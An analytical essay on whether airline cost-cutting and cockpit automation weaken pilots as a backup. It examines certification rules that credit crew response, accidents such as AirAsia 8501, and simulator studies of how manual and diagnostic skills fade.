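# Does cost-cutting erode the human backup to automation? Evidence from airline pilot training

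## The pilot as backup to the automation, and the claim to be tested

A modern airliner has two pilots and automatic systems that do most of the flying. Soon after take-off, these systems take over the steering, the climb and descent, and the engine power, and they usually keep control until shortly before landing. The pilots plan, supervise and talk to air traffic control. They are also the backup to the automation, so they must notice when it has failed or erred and take over in time. This ability depends on training, which costs money, and on everyday practice, which automation greatly reduces. Critics often say that, to save money, aircraft manufacturers and airlines rely on automation and train people less, and that this weakens a backup regulators and passengers still count on.

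### An ordinary flight

Before departure, the pilots enter the route, the aircraft's weight and the forecast winds into the flight management computer, which calculates a path with a height and speed for each point. Two other systems carry out the plan. The autopilot moves the control surfaces to hold a heading, a height or the computed path, and the autothrottle (autothrust on an Airbus) sets engine power. A flight director draws bars on the main display that show how far to raise the nose or bank the wings, so that a pilot flying by hand can follow them.

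At any time, one pilot, the "pilot flying", controls the aircraft's path. The other, the "pilot monitoring", watches the aircraft and its systems, calls out deviations and intervenes if necessary. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) gives these definitions in its 2017 guidance, *Standard Operating Procedures and Pilot Monitoring Duties for Flight Deck Crewmembers*. The captain and first officer can each take either role. The monitoring pilot was called the "pilot not flying" until the FAA began in 2003 to favour a name that describes what that pilot does. The change matters because US accident investigators have listed many cases in which poor monitoring played a part, including Air France flight 447 and Asiana flight 214.

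On most flights, the pilot flying takes off by hand, engages the autopilot within a few minutes and disconnects it with the runway in sight. According to the FAA's *Flightpath Management* (2022), which is non-binding advice to airlines, pilots on average fly manually for only a small part of their flying time, usually just at take-off and landing. A training manager told Pierobon (2021), for the Flight Safety Foundation article *Lost Skills*, that a long-haul pilot may log around 900 hours a year but fly very few of them by hand.

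Manual flying is a matter of degree. The FAA counts any time in which a pilot physically controls pitch (nose up or down), roll (bank), yaw (nose left or right) or thrust (engine power), even if some automatic systems stay on. A pilot can steer by hand while the autothrottle controls speed and the flight director shows where to point the nose. With all of these systems off, the pilot must read speed, height and position from the instruments, work out what the aircraft will do next, and move the controls to suit, while talking to a colleague and a controller. Much of the skill is therefore mental, which matters when asking whether it fades.

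Pilots most often take back control themselves, by pressing a button. Sometimes the autopilot disconnects on its own, for instance because it has lost reliable data from a sensor, and an alarm alerts the crew that they are now flying. It is harder for pilots when the automation stays on but does the wrong thing, because it has slipped into a mode nobody intended or someone typed in a wrong number, since there may be no alarm. The FAA cites one sample, from an airline trade body's 2015 guidance on data entry, in which pilots missed 44% of such errors. Automation dependency means accepting what the automation does without adequately checking that it is what was wanted. The worry is an old one, and Pierobon traces the phrase "children of the magenta", after the colour on the displays that pilots were following, to a 1997 American Airlines training video.

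Taking over from the automation can involve a lot of work. In a runaway trim, one of the FAA's examples, the mechanism that balances the aircraft nose-up or nose-down keeps moving and the pilots cannot stop it. They have to take manual control, identify the problem, carry out the first steps from memory, diagnose the fault, run the checklists, arrange a diversion with air traffic control and land an aircraft that is still out of balance. They also have to agree on who does what. Accident analyses have found crews in which the monitoring pilot seized the controls while the startled colleague kept flying, leaving nobody to monitor.

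### From licence to recurrent training

A pilot first earns a licence, learning to fly by hand in small aircraft that handle very differently from a large jet. The pilot then earns a type rating, the qualification to fly a particular aircraft type. When a manufacturer brings out a new variant of a type, pilots who already fly the older one take differences training instead of starting again. This training ranges from reading a document to simulator sessions, and US rules grade it in five levels from A to E. Level B needs only a computer course or similar aids. For an airline with thousands of pilots, a computer course costs far less than simulator sessions, and Boeing made avoiding simulator training a design goal for the 737 MAX.

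Qualified pilots then return for recurrent training and checking throughout their careers, typically in a simulator and often twice a year. US rules require six manually flown exercises in both initial and recurrent training. *Pilot Training Improvements to Address Automation Dependency*, a paper that the United States and three other countries submitted to ICAO, the UN's civil aviation agency, in 2019, lists them: arrivals and departures, slow flight, recovery from a bounced landing, recovery from an upset (an unintended aircraft attitude), recovery from a full stall, and flight with unreliable airspeed readings. In the last exercise, the pilot must ignore the false readings and fly by pitch and power alone.

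Pilots train for all this in the full-flight simulator, a moving replica of a cockpit that regulators approve for training and testing in place of the aircraft. It lets crews rehearse what is too rare or too dangerous to practise in the air. According to Pierobon, some pilots on a new aircraft type have flown only in the simulator even a routine manoeuvre like the go-around, in which the crew abandons a landing and climbs away.

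A pilot who passes a simulator check may still not be ready to take over from the automation. The FAA warns that many of the required exercises are well known and repetitive, and so may not measure a pilot's underlying skill. A test that begins with the aircraft already lined up with the runway, wheels and flaps down, checks little beyond motor control. The agency prefers a visual approach flown by hand from 20 miles out, without flight director, autothrust or guidance from controllers, because the pilot must then plan the descent as well as fly it. An airline can therefore meet every checking requirement without its pilots' wider skills being tested.

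### The claim as five premises

The claim that cost-cutting erodes the human backup depends on five premises. If any of them is false, the claim fails or must be weakened.

1. Safety arguments count on the human backup. A safety argument is the documented reasoning by which a maker or operator shows a regulator that a system is safe enough, and it may take for granted how fast and how correctly a pilot will react to a failure. If designers assumed nothing of the kind, a less skilful pilot would leave their reasoning intact.
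2. The backup's skill fades without practice. Comparisons between pilots with more and less recent practice can test this. Should old skill survive years of disuse, the loss of everyday hand-flying would be harmless.
3. Firms save money by training less, and they do not bear the whole loss when a crash follows. Some of it is an external cost, which falls on passengers, their families and others outside the firm. A company that paid for every consequence of thin training would have reason enough to train well.
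4. Manufacturers and airlines act on that incentive. Having a motive is not the same as acting on it, so the evidence has to come from decisions: design requirements, contracts, internal messages, training budgets.
5. Regulation does not fully correct the problem. Where the rules already force every airline to train to the standard that the safety argument assumes, thrift has nothing left to cut.

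The accusation that someone traded safety for money depends on the fourth premise. The other premises could all be true, and pilots could be becoming a weaker backup to the automation, without anyone having made that trade.

### Three causal stories

People arguing about automation and training tend to conflate three accounts of how the two are connected, and often treat evidence for one as evidence for another.

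On one account, firms buy automation to save on crew or training. One precedent is the flight engineer, a third crew member whom two-pilot cockpits made redundant. Sales documents that price the training a buyer will avoid would support this account, as would a design brief that capped training. The account would be weaker if airlines would have bought the same equipment without those savings. They often have other reasons to buy it. Pierobon mentions comfort, efficiency and precise flying, which lets air traffic control reduce the vertical distance between aircraft.

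Another possibility is that airlines automate the cockpit for whatever reason, and managers then conclude that pilots need less preparation and cut it. Testing this would take syllabuses and simulator hours from before and after the automation arrived, and a record of why any training was cut. At least one kind of training has increased, according to an official of the airlines' trade association, who told Pierobon that the industry made extra training in preventing and recovering from upsets compulsory after several prominent accidents around 2010. This counts against a simple picture of steady decline, but it is weak evidence of what airlines would have chosen themselves, because the training became compulsory only after people had died.

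Pilots may also lose everyday practice without any cuts, while their training stays the same. Flight recorders can show how many minutes pilots fly by hand, and an airline's operator policy, its written rules for its pilots, sets out what they may do. Airlines may restrict manual flying for reasons other than money. According to Pierobon, some do so because their own records connect it with incidents. Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis*, a trade-press report, lists pilots' fear of flags from flight data monitoring, the routine analysis of recorded flights, alongside restrictive policies and too much reliance on simulators. The FAA adds that some pilots on very long flights get less practice because extra crew members share the landings.

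If an airline could replace the lost practice with more simulator time but declines because of the price, it is economising on the backup even though it has cut no course. This is hard to document because few firms keep a record of training they never considered. This account would be wrong if pilots still fly by hand as much as they used to, or if airlines have made up for the lost practice. Some operators do make up for it. The training company FlightSafety International told Pierobon that it and many of its customers now focus on the problem, which can mean more simulator time on manual flying.

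A survey in which many pilots say they feel rusty therefore supports the view that pilots have lost practice, but it does not show that airlines shortened training to save money. The remedies also differ, since an airline can restore lost practice through a policy change that costs very little, while restoring a shortened course takes money.

### Safer flying with a weaker backup

The best reply to the charge that cost-cutting erodes the human backup is that automation has made flying far safer. Even if pilots are more out of practice than their predecessors, fewer people may die than when crews did more of the work themselves.

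Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (2026) compares fly-by-wire jets, introduced in 1988, with the previous generation, introduced in 1980, which had electronic displays and flight management systems. In fly-by-wire aircraft, computers relay the pilot's commands to the control surfaces and can block a command that would stall the aircraft or roll it too far. Over the ten years to 2025, the fly-by-wire jets averaged 0.04 fatal accidents per million flights and the previous generation 0.14. For loss of control in flight, the kind of accident in which manual skill ought to matter most, the fly-by-wire jets' fatal accident rate was 91% lower.

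These figures come from Airbus, whose own aircraft made 79% of the fly-by-wire flights in 2025. Airbus counts the 737 MAX, which had two fatal crashes, in the older generation because it is not fly-by-wire. It also left out the Boeing 787 crash of June 2025, which killed 260 people, because investigators had not yet settled its cause. At no more than 21 million flights a year, a rate of 0.04 means fewer than ten accidents in a decade, so adding these three crashes would raise the rate noticeably but would not close the gap.

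A more serious limitation is that jets of both generations have autopilots, autothrottles and flight management computers, so pilots of the older ones probably don't fly by hand much more. The comparison mostly measures the effect of fly-by-wire protection, along with any other differences between newer and older fleets and the airlines that fly them. It is good evidence that this kind of automation prevents accidents, but it doesn't test whether lost practice causes some of those that remain. Airbus itself attributes part of the fall in accident rates to regulation, safety culture and better training.

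A falling death rate does not refute the charge, but it does mean that supporters cannot argue that flying is becoming more dangerous. They need to show that fewer people would die if pilots were better prepared and the automation stayed the same, and that cost-cutting explains why pilots are not better prepared. According to the paper before ICAO, automation has enhanced safety, but it is also "likely" reducing practice and "potentially" degrading skill. A defender of the industry could argue that a dollar spent on protective systems saves more lives than a dollar spent on simulator hours. That may be right, and it would make a weaker human backup a reasonable choice, but only if the people who certify aircraft stopped assuming a strong one.

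## Where safety arguments count on the pilot

The people who certify aircraft still assume a capable pilot. An airliner passes its safety assessment partly because the manufacturer expects the crew to notice and handle certain failures, and this expectation can change the failure rate a regulator will accept.

In the United States the assessment follows 14 CFR 25.1309, a section of the federal airworthiness standards that applies, with a few exceptions, to every system on a large aircraft. The manufacturer's engineers start from functions, such as showing the pilots their airspeed, and work out what would happen if the aircraft lost each function or performed it wrongly. Each outcome is called a failure condition, which is the effect of one or more failures on the aircraft and the people in it. Blocked airspeed probes, for example, are failures that can produce the failure condition of both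 pilots seeing false airspeeds. The engineers then place each failure condition in one of five severity classes, which determines how often it is allowed to occur.

### Severity and permitted frequency

The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the agency's advice to manufacturers on meeting the rule, defines the classes by what happens to the aircraft, its occupants and its pilots.

| Class | Effect on the aircraft | Effect on the pilots | Highest permitted frequency |
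|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | None | None | No limit |
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins | Slightly more work | About once in 1,000 flight hours |
| Major | Significantly smaller safety margins | Significantly more work, or conditions that make them less efficient | About once in 100,000 flight hours |
| Hazardous | Much smaller safety margins | Too much work or distress for anyone to rely on them | About once in 10 million flight hours |
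| Catastrophic | Usually the loss of the aircraft, with two or more deaths | Death or incapacitation | About once in a billion flight hours |

The frequencies are averages over the working lives of all aircraft of a type. They are also approximate, because data on how often components fail are rarely precise, and the FAA may accept a result two or three times over the limit.

No single failure is allowed to cause a catastrophic failure condition, however unlikely that failure is. More severe conditions also require more proof. For a major failure condition, the manufacturer can often rely on a design review and the good record of a similar system on other aircraft, but hazardous and catastrophic ones normally need a detailed analysis.

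The present US rule took effect on 26 September 2024. The older text, reproduced in LegalFix's *Equipment, systems, and installations*, had two levels. Failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing had to be "extremely improbable", and lesser ones that would reduce the ability of the aircraft or crew to cope had to be "improbable". The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024) set separate limits for major, hazardous and catastrophic failure conditions. The European Union's aviation regulator, EASA, had adopted the corresponding recommendations in 2003, and the training company Sassofia's summary of the European text (2024) gives the same three limits and the same ban on catastrophic single failures. According to the FAA, most of the remaining differences between the two sets of rules are in wording or structure.

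### How the pilot's response changes the class

Engineers have to judge what a crew can manage when they classify a failure condition, because the definitions of the classes depend partly on it. A condition counts as minor only if it calls for actions well within the crew's capabilities, and as hazardous when the crew may be too overloaded to do their work properly.

The response expected of the crew can also move a failure condition into a less severe class. The FAA tells manufacturers to consider anything that would make the effects milder, including the crew's ability to recognise the failure and limit the damage. Suppose a fault makes the nose drift down. If nobody reacts, the aircraft hits the ground, which is catastrophic. If the manufacturer can show that a crew will notice, hold the nose up and switch off the faulty system, the remaining effects are extra work and a smaller safety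 margin, so the manufacturer may class the failure condition as major. Boeing relied on such an assumption when it assessed MCAS, the 737 MAX software that could push the nose down by itself.

The manufacturer has to justify this credit. It should verify that the warning will appear in every relevant situation, that pilots will recognise it, and that they can reasonably be expected to respond correctly in time. It should consult pilots and human-performance specialists, and in complex cases it may have to confirm their view in a simulator or in flight. It must also consider what happens if the pilots do nothing or act late. If inaction could be disastrous, the warning has to come while the crew can still save the aircraft. The FAA adds that manufacturers should not use crew action as a substitute for sound design.

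If pilots can recognise the warning and the required actions do not overload them, the FAA lets the manufacturer treat those actions as "satisfactorily accomplished". The manufacturer then calculates risk as if pilots perform those actions correctly every time.

FAA guidance allows a manufacturer to count on the crew's response in its safety assessment if the pilots can cope without neglecting other safety tasks and "without requiring exceptional pilot skill or strength". The guidance has no legal force. The regulation itself, section 25.1309, limits how often failures may occur and requires the manufacturer to give the crew timely information about unsafe conditions and to design the aircraft to minimise crew errors. It does not define how skilled the crew must be.

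The test limits what a design may demand of pilots but sets no minimum for what pilots can do. What counts as exceptional depends on what ordinary pilots can do at the time. If most crews could once fly a jet home on pitch and power alone, and fewer can now, the task has become closer to exceptional even though the design hasn't changed. The FAA wants the credit to be consistent with experience in service, but that experience comes from earlier years, when pilots may have had more practice.

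### An illustration in numbers

The frequency limits in the example below are real, but the fault, the fleet and the pilots' failure rates are invented. In this example, the nose-down fault kills everyone on board if the pilots fail to respond correctly, and otherwise does no lasting harm. The risk of a crash is then the frequency of the fault multiplied by the pilots' failure rate.

If the manufacturer classes the fault as catastrophic, it may occur about once in a billion flight hours. If the manufacturer counts on the pilots and classes it as major, it may occur about once in 100,000 hours, which is 10,000 times as often. For the crash risk to stay at one in a billion, the pilots must fail no more than once in 10,000 times:

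1/100,000 × 1/10,000 = 1/1,000,000,000

Now suppose that the pilots fail once in 100 times:

1/100,000 × 1/100 = 1/10,000,000

The crash risk is now 100 times higher, although the equipment is as reliable as before. A fleet of about 3,000 aircraft, each flying nine hours a day, flies roughly 10 million hours a year, so this fault would occur about 100 times a year. The fleet would have one crash a century with the better pilots and one a year with the worse ones.

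How reliable pilots must be depends on how far the fault's class has dropped. If the manufacturer had classed the same fault as hazardous, it could occur only once in 10 million hours, and pilots could fail once in 100 times while the crash risk stayed at one in a billion hours.

Reclassifying the fault also exempts it from the ban on single failures, which covers only catastrophic failure conditions. Once everyone has accepted that pilots will cope, a single broken sensor may therefore be allowed to cause the fault.

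The multiplication also assumes that pilots are no more likely to fail when the fault occurs than at any other time. But a fault can bring smoke, violent movement or a burst of other warnings, and the FAA asks manufacturers to take such conditions into account. A gap in training is a further problem because both pilots in the cockpit may share it, as may every crew at the airline. Engineers do not count two pieces of hardware as independent safeguards when one cause could disable both, and for the same reason two pilots who have never practised a particular manoeuvre are not fully independent.

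For most emergencies, nobody knows how often real crews fail. Pilots often missed the data-entry errors, which shows that the failure rate can be very high when there is no alarm. But a typing mistake is a poor guide to how a crew would handle a loud and obvious failure.

### What manufacturers have disclosed

Manufacturers generally keep their safety assessments confidential, so outsiders can seldom find out what a company assumed about pilots. ICAO tried asking manufacturers about these assumptions. The request for a study came from the 2019 paper on automation dependency, which Canada, Peru, Trinidad and Tobago and the United States submitted together, according to ATW's *US-led group urges ICAO to study cockpit automation dependence*. The four countries wanted ICAO to give the work to a new Personnel Training and Licensing Panel, and wanted countries that design airliners to work with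 the manufacturers on training.

The panel completed its automation study in 2023, and ICAO later published it as Circular 361. The panel reviewed accidents and airline policies and sent a survey to seven manufacturers, three of which answered.

Three answers are too few to represent the industry, and companies that were comfortable with their assumptions may have been more willing to reply. The other four may have had legal or commercial reasons to keep quiet, so their silence does not show that they had something to hide. Still, the UN's aviation agency got answers from fewer than half the manufacturers it asked, and an airline or a pilots' union is unlikely to do much better.

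The study did identify concerns about how training and operations treat automated and manual flight. In a paper submitted to ICAO's assembly in July 2025, the United States and the international federation of airline pilots' associations went further and used the study to argue that ICAO should reconsider its current definitions of pilot competence. The federation has an interest in more training for its members, but the point matters for certification regardless. If regulators are unsure what a competent pilot should be able to do by hand, manufacturers will struggle to decide what would take exceptional skill.

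### AirAsia Indonesia flight 8501

So far the manufacturer has relied on pilots to make up for failures in the machine. People can also rely on the machine to make a pilot's skill unnecessary, and a 2014 crash shows the danger of doing so.

On 28 December 2014 an AirAsia Indonesia Airbus A320 flying from Surabaya to Singapore crashed into the sea, killing all 162 people on board. Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee reported in 2015 that a cracked solder joint in the system that limits rudder movement had set off the same warning four times during the flight. The data recorded from the fourth warning matched what happens when someone pulls the circuit breakers of the computers involved. The autopilot and autothrust disconnected, and the flight controls switched to a degraded mode called alternate law.

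Alternate law removes much of the A320's fly-by-wire protection. The aircraft rolled more than 50 degrees to the left. The first officer, who was flying, pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed steeply, stalled and never recovered.

Neither pilot had trained in upset recovery on the A320. The airline had followed the Airbus training manual, in which Airbus stated that fly-by-wire controls and their protections made this training unnecessary. Airbus was right that the protections prevent most upsets, and the low rate of loss-of-control accidents among fly-by-wire jets supports this. But the protections can fail, and pilots then need to know how to recover from an upset.

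The missing training was one of several causes. Repairing a part that had given trouble many times, or leaving the circuit breakers alone, would probably have prevented the crash too. Leaving out the exercise saved simulator time, but the manual's stated reason was technical, with no sign that money was a factor. The case is therefore good evidence that automation can lead people to drop training, but it offers little evidence about cost-cutting.

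That crew may not be the only one to struggle with degraded controls. Halldale reported from a 2025 training conference that even senior instructors sometimes had trouble flying straight and level with degraded flight-control laws. This account is anecdotal and includes no figures.

### Engineering judgement instead of numbers

An engineer who certifies aircraft could fairly object to the worked example, because safety assessments don't state that pilots fail once in 10,000 times. The FAA's guidance says it does not consider numerical estimates of crew error feasible, and it relies on the judgement of experienced engineers and pilots instead. As a precaution, manufacturers must assume that any single component can fail on any flight, and they should allow for the errors that crews can reasonably be expected to make. If they cannot validate an important assumption, the FAA tells them to add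 margin to the design or the analysis, or to show that the conclusion would hold even if the assumption were wrong.

Safety arguments count on the human backup for only some failures. Many failures have no serious effect because a second system takes over, so a less skilful pilot makes little difference to them. A loss of pilot skill weakens the safety argument only where the manufacturer has placed a failure condition in a lower severity class because it expects the crew to respond. Manufacturers do not publish how many failure conditions they classify this way, so outsiders cannot tell how much of an airliner's safety case depends on the crew.

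But the assumption remains even when the number is left out. If a failure would destroy the aircraft unless the pilots acted, an engineer who classes it as major has assumed that the pilots will almost always act correctly. That assumption is harder to test without a figure. An airline can compare a manufacturer's predicted failure rate for a valve with its own workshop records, but it has no predicted rate to compare with pilots' simulator results, only a "reasonable expectation" that they will succeed.

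US authorities have pressed manufacturers to be more explicit about their assumptions. In 2014 the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, recommended that the FAA give its engineers guidance and training to ensure that manufacturers identify and justify the assumptions in their safety assessments of new technology. The FAA presents its 2024 guidance as the answer to that recommendation. Congress went further in a 2020 law on aircraft certification, instructing the agency to emphasise clear documentation of failure modes and of how long pilots take to respond to them. Better documents would let a regulator see what a manufacturer had assumed, but not whether the assumption was still true after the aircraft had been in service for 20 years.

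### Whether the assumed pilot still exists

Regulators have a way to keep old assumptions about hardware true. Some faults stay hidden until something else breaks. If the safety assessment relies on mechanics finding such a fault, section 25.1309 requires the manufacturer to make the inspection a mandatory maintenance task. The FAA also wants manufacturers to limit how long a dangerous hidden fault can persist. One way to do this is to keep the chance that the fault is present at or below one in 1,000.

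A pilot's lost skill is much like a hidden fault, because no warning light comes on and the loss may show only when another failure calls for the skill. But the safety assessment has much less control over pilots than over equipment. The manufacturer should take the crew's training into account and may sometimes need to recommend more. It must also ensure that the flight manual describes every crew action on which the assessment relies. But section 25.1309 does not require anyone to check at set intervals that pilots can still perform those actions. Airlines test their pilots under separate training rules, and simulator examiners work from those rules rather than the manufacturer's assumptions.

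Experience in service gives some feedback, but it is slow and partial. One use the FAA describes is relaxing precautions. A manufacturer that added extra margin because it lacked data can collect data after certification and use it, for example, to lengthen the interval between system checks. The good record of an existing system can also help a similar one on another aircraft win approval. That record reflects the pilots as well as the equipment. If earlier crews handled a fault well, the new system benefits from their performance even though its own pilots may have had less practice.

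Responsibility is also divided between countries. An airliner designed and certified in one country may fly for airlines in dozens of others, each with its own authority that supervises pilots. The US Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General examined the FAA's work with foreign authorities and reported that countries have different requirements for pilots' use of automation. A manufacturer may therefore assume that pilots are trained to one country's standard, but sell the aircraft to an airline that follows another.

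An airline and a manufacturer could use their safety management systems, which are companies' own processes for finding and controlling hazards, to compare how crews respond with how the designers expected them to respond. The FAA's *Safety Management Systems* (2024) extended the duty to run such a system to aircraft producers and smaller operators. However, a general duty to look for hazards does not guarantee that anyone will make this comparison.

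It would also need data that many organisations lack. When ICAO surveyed airlines and training organisations in 2023 about competency-based training, which assesses pilots against defined abilities, one of their main concerns was that they had no process for collecting data on whether it worked. The United States and the pilots' federation argued in their 2025 paper that monitoring should continue after pilots finish training and begin flying for an airline. ICAO's panel is still working on automation dependency, according to Straume (2026), *Participation in ICAO Personnel Training and Licensing Panel (PTLP)*, a paper for the air traffic controllers' federation. Monitoring pilots after training could show how quickly and correctly crews respond to failures, but regulators could compare the results with the safety assessments only if manufacturers had recorded how they expected crews to respond.

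## Does skill fade when automation does the flying?

An airliner may fly for decades without anyone rechecking the assumptions made about its pilots, so it matters how well their skills last when automation does most of the flying. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge gave the classic reasons to expect skills to fade in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which is mainly about industrial plants but includes some examples from the cockpit.

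Bainbridge's argument starts with a designer who regards people as unreliable and automates as much as possible. The operator keeps the tasks that the designer could not automate, including taking over when something goes wrong. Operators used to learn how to do this by controlling the process every day, but now they only watch it. They also have to take over when the process is behaving strangely and controlling it takes more skill than usual. More reliable automation gives them even less practice, because it fails less often. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, which contradicts the expectation that more reliable automation will reduce an airline's training bill.

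Taking over from automation requires manual control, the thinking behind it, and monitoring, and these skills may fade at different rates. An experienced plant operator can change a setting smoothly with few movements, but one who is out of practice keeps overshooting as they correct, and cannot easily tell whether the odd response comes from a fault or from their own misjudgment. Thinking depends on knowledge, which people recall more easily the more they use it, and on an up-to-date picture of what the system is doing. Some plant operators came in 15 to 30 minutes before taking over the controls to build up that picture, but a pilot whose autopilot suddenly disconnects doesn't have that time.

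Attention may limit pilots' monitoring more than skill does, in which case practice will not help much. Laboratory studies have found that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it.

Bainbridge drew on studies of plant operators, not pilots. Britain's Civil Aviation Authority warned in *Flight Crew Reliance on Automation* (2004) that airline crews might likewise no longer have the skills to react properly when automation failed. There was little direct evidence either way at the time, and most of the experiments came over the next 12 years.

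### Hand control

Researchers can test whether manual flying skill fades by comparing pilots who often fly by hand with pilots who seldom do. Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues (2014) made this comparison in *A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots*, using 57 Airbus pilots from a large European airline. They chose the pilots at random because volunteers might be unusually good, although two volunteers had to replace captains who were ill. In the previous 30 days, the 27 long-haul captains had made an average of 3.4 landings, and the 30 short-haul first officers had made an average of 16.6.

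Near the end of a simulated night flight, the researchers disabled the autopilot and flight director. The pilots then had to fly the approach by hand, following the instrument landing system, a pair of radio beams that mark the path to the runway. They flew on raw data, meaning they used the basic instruments without computed guidance. Licensing standards allow a deviation of one dot on the display. Seven captains (26%) exceeded that limit, compared with two first officers (7%), and the captains' typical error was more than twice as large.

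The captains were also 20 years older than the first officers on average, and their simulator represented an aircraft more than four times as heavy. Their last two training sessions had focused on decision-making, while the first officers had reportedly practised manual flying.

For *Flying the Needles* (2016), Haslbeck and Hoermann tested 126 randomly selected pilots, with captains and first officers from both long-haul and short-haul fleets. Long-haul pilots flew less accurately than short-haul pilots, and recent practice predicted accuracy better than total flying hours or time since flight school did. The design separates practice from seniority, but the two groups may still differ in other ways, such as fatigue.

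Ebbatson (2009) reached a similar conclusion in his doctoral thesis, *The Loss of Manual Flying Skills in Pilots of Highly Automated Airliners*. He gave pilots a demanding manual task, and an examiner rated a significant proportion of them as poor. Their performance depended on how much they had flown by hand recently, and hardly on how much they had done so over their careers. Recent practice affected how well they held their airspeed, and poor airspeed control often features in accidents involving poor manual flying.

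Ebbatson opens with the pilots of an Airbus A321 who chose to land by hand in good weather at Nottingham East Midlands airport. They forgot to select the approach mode, so the flight director gave no cue to descend, and they were soon slightly too high. They turned the flight director off and continued on raw data. This should have been manageable, but the aircraft kept drifting off the correct path, lost too much speed and struck its tail on the runway. Investigators found nothing wrong with the aircraft and identified inadequate manual flying as a significant factor.

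*Diminishing Skills?* (Gillen, 2010) seems to contradict the finding that recent practice matters. It reports on 30 pilots from US airlines who flew five manoeuvres on raw data without a briefing. A check pilot graded each manoeuvre from 1 to 5, where 4 met the standard for an airline transport pilot's certificate and 3 meant minor deviations, promptly corrected. Average grades ranged from under 2.4 for a holding pattern to 3.2 for take-off. Pilots of widebody aircraft did no worse than pilots of narrowbody aircraft, who take off and land far more often.

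With only 12 widebody and 18 narrowbody pilots, however, Gillen could have missed a real difference, and a five-point grade is less precise than a recording of the flight path. The widebody pilots also had more experience on older aircraft, which may have made up for fewer landings. Both groups may also have had little practice on raw data, because a pilot can make many landings by hand while following the flight director. The study by Haslbeck and Hoermann was larger and used a random sample, so it deserves more weight on this point.

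In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), a NASA-led team of Casner, Geven and colleagues tested 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots and judged their hand control "mostly intact". Only two said they ever practised with both the autopilot and the flight director off. When descending towards the airport on raw data, the pilots missed 10% of their assigned heights by more than 300 feet, compared with 2% on autopilot. With so few pilots, chance could explain that difference.

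Much of the disagreement comes from how the researchers defined an error. Casner and colleagues counted a pilot as off course only when the needle reached the end of its scale. Haslbeck and colleagues used the much stricter licensing limit of one dot. A pilot who strayed past one dot and then corrected could therefore look competent in the first study and substandard in the second.

The results suggest that pilots who do little flying by hand become rusty but can usually still control the aircraft. Gillen mentions two failures in ten years at one participating airline that left crews with basic instruments, and both crews landed safely. In an emergency, however, a rusty pilot who has to concentrate on holding the aircraft steady has less attention left for finding out what is wrong.

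### Thinking and diagnosis

The same 747 pilots did much worse when they had to keep track of the flight themselves. Casner and colleagues asked them to navigate by radio beacon, without the flight management computer or its map. Only one of the 16 finished without a significant error. Seven misjudged the point at which to abandon the approach, and three descended below the minimum height on the chart. Nearly all could still operate the beacon equipment, but they had trouble knowing where they were and what had to happen next.

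None of these pilots practised navigating this way, and an airline could reasonably reply that they rarely need to. Losing an obsolete skill does not make a pilot a worse backup. The instrument failures in the same experiment are more relevant, because a safety argument may well depend on the crew being able to handle them.

In one test, the pilot's altimeter lagged behind the aircraft's true height. The other altimeters were correct, but 12 of the 16 pilots strayed more than 300 feet from their assigned height, including all five who did not check the other altimeters. In another test, the researchers blocked the air-pressure system, which made every airspeed reading wrong. Fifteen pilots slowed until they set off the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of an approaching stall. In a stall, the wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose lift. Fourteen pilots lowered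 the nose at the first warning, but only five added power. Half solved the problem within two warnings, and the rest had between four and 13.

The test was harsher than most real failures because the researchers had switched off the alerts that normally identify a faulty instrument and told the second pilot not to point anything out. A normal crew would probably have done better. Sixteen is also a small sample, although John Hansman, an aviation researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), told Inside Science (*How Cockpit Computers Prejudice Pilots’ Performance*, 2014) that the size was reasonable for such expensive experiments.

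It is less clear that these pilots had lost a skill. Casner and colleagues had no earlier scores and no comparison group with more practice. They relied on the pilots' memories, and 13 of the 16 recalled considerable early training in puzzling instrument readings. Casner told Inside Science that pilots noticed problems well but investigated them badly, and that nobody was really teaching them how to troubleshoot. If he is right, part of the weakness comes from a lack of training and would exist even without automation.

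Stronger evidence that thinking skills fade comes from a 1971 experiment by Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer, which Casner and colleagues summarise. The researchers trained pilots until they were proficient, stopped them flying for four months, and then tested them. The pilots' hand control held up well if they had learned it well. Their ability to recall procedures, do mental calculations and keep track of position deteriorated significantly. These pilots did not fly at all during the break, whereas an airline pilot using autopilot can maintain some of these skills by following what the computers are doing.

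### Attention to the automation

Many pilots do not follow the flight closely when the autopilot is on. Casner and colleagues interrupted pilots about every two minutes to ask what they were thinking about. With the autopilot flying, 20% of their thoughts had nothing to do with the flight. This fell to 12% when they flew by hand with the flight director, and to 7% when they flew by hand using only raw instrument data.

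Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors. They also set off more stall warnings when the airspeed readings failed, with a correlation of 0.76 (1 is perfect). Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots keep their thinking skills by following along with the automation and lose them when their minds wander. That is plausible, but the correlation does not establish it, because pilots who are easily distracted may have been worse at diagnosing faults from the start.

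If pilots can learn to watch automation more actively, they can maintain some skills on every ordinary flight at almost no cost. Casner and colleagues recommend trying this but doubt whether people can get much better at watching a system that seldom fails. If pilots can't, airlines will need to provide separate practice or rely on better alarms.

### How much practice keeps a skill alive

The cost of keeping a good human backup depends on how much practice pilots need and how long its effects last. Nobody has measured either precisely for airline pilots. None of the simulator studies retested rusty pilots after extra practice, so they don't show how many hours would restore a lost skill.

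As a rough limit, the 1971 experiment shows that thinking skills can fade noticeably within four months without any practice. Casner and colleagues see the same pattern in the minimum US requirements for pilots, which allow almost two years without flying before a solo flight in good visibility but only six months before a flight on instruments.

In the European comparison by Haslbeck and colleagues, all 57 pilots were flying regularly and had four simulator events a year. Even so, a quarter of the long-haul captains, who made about three landings a month, fell outside licensing limits. Nearly all the short-haul first officers, who made about 17 landings a month, stayed within them. The amount of practice a pilot needs may therefore lie between these two levels, but it also depends on what the pilot practises, since the captains' latest sessions had included less manual flying.

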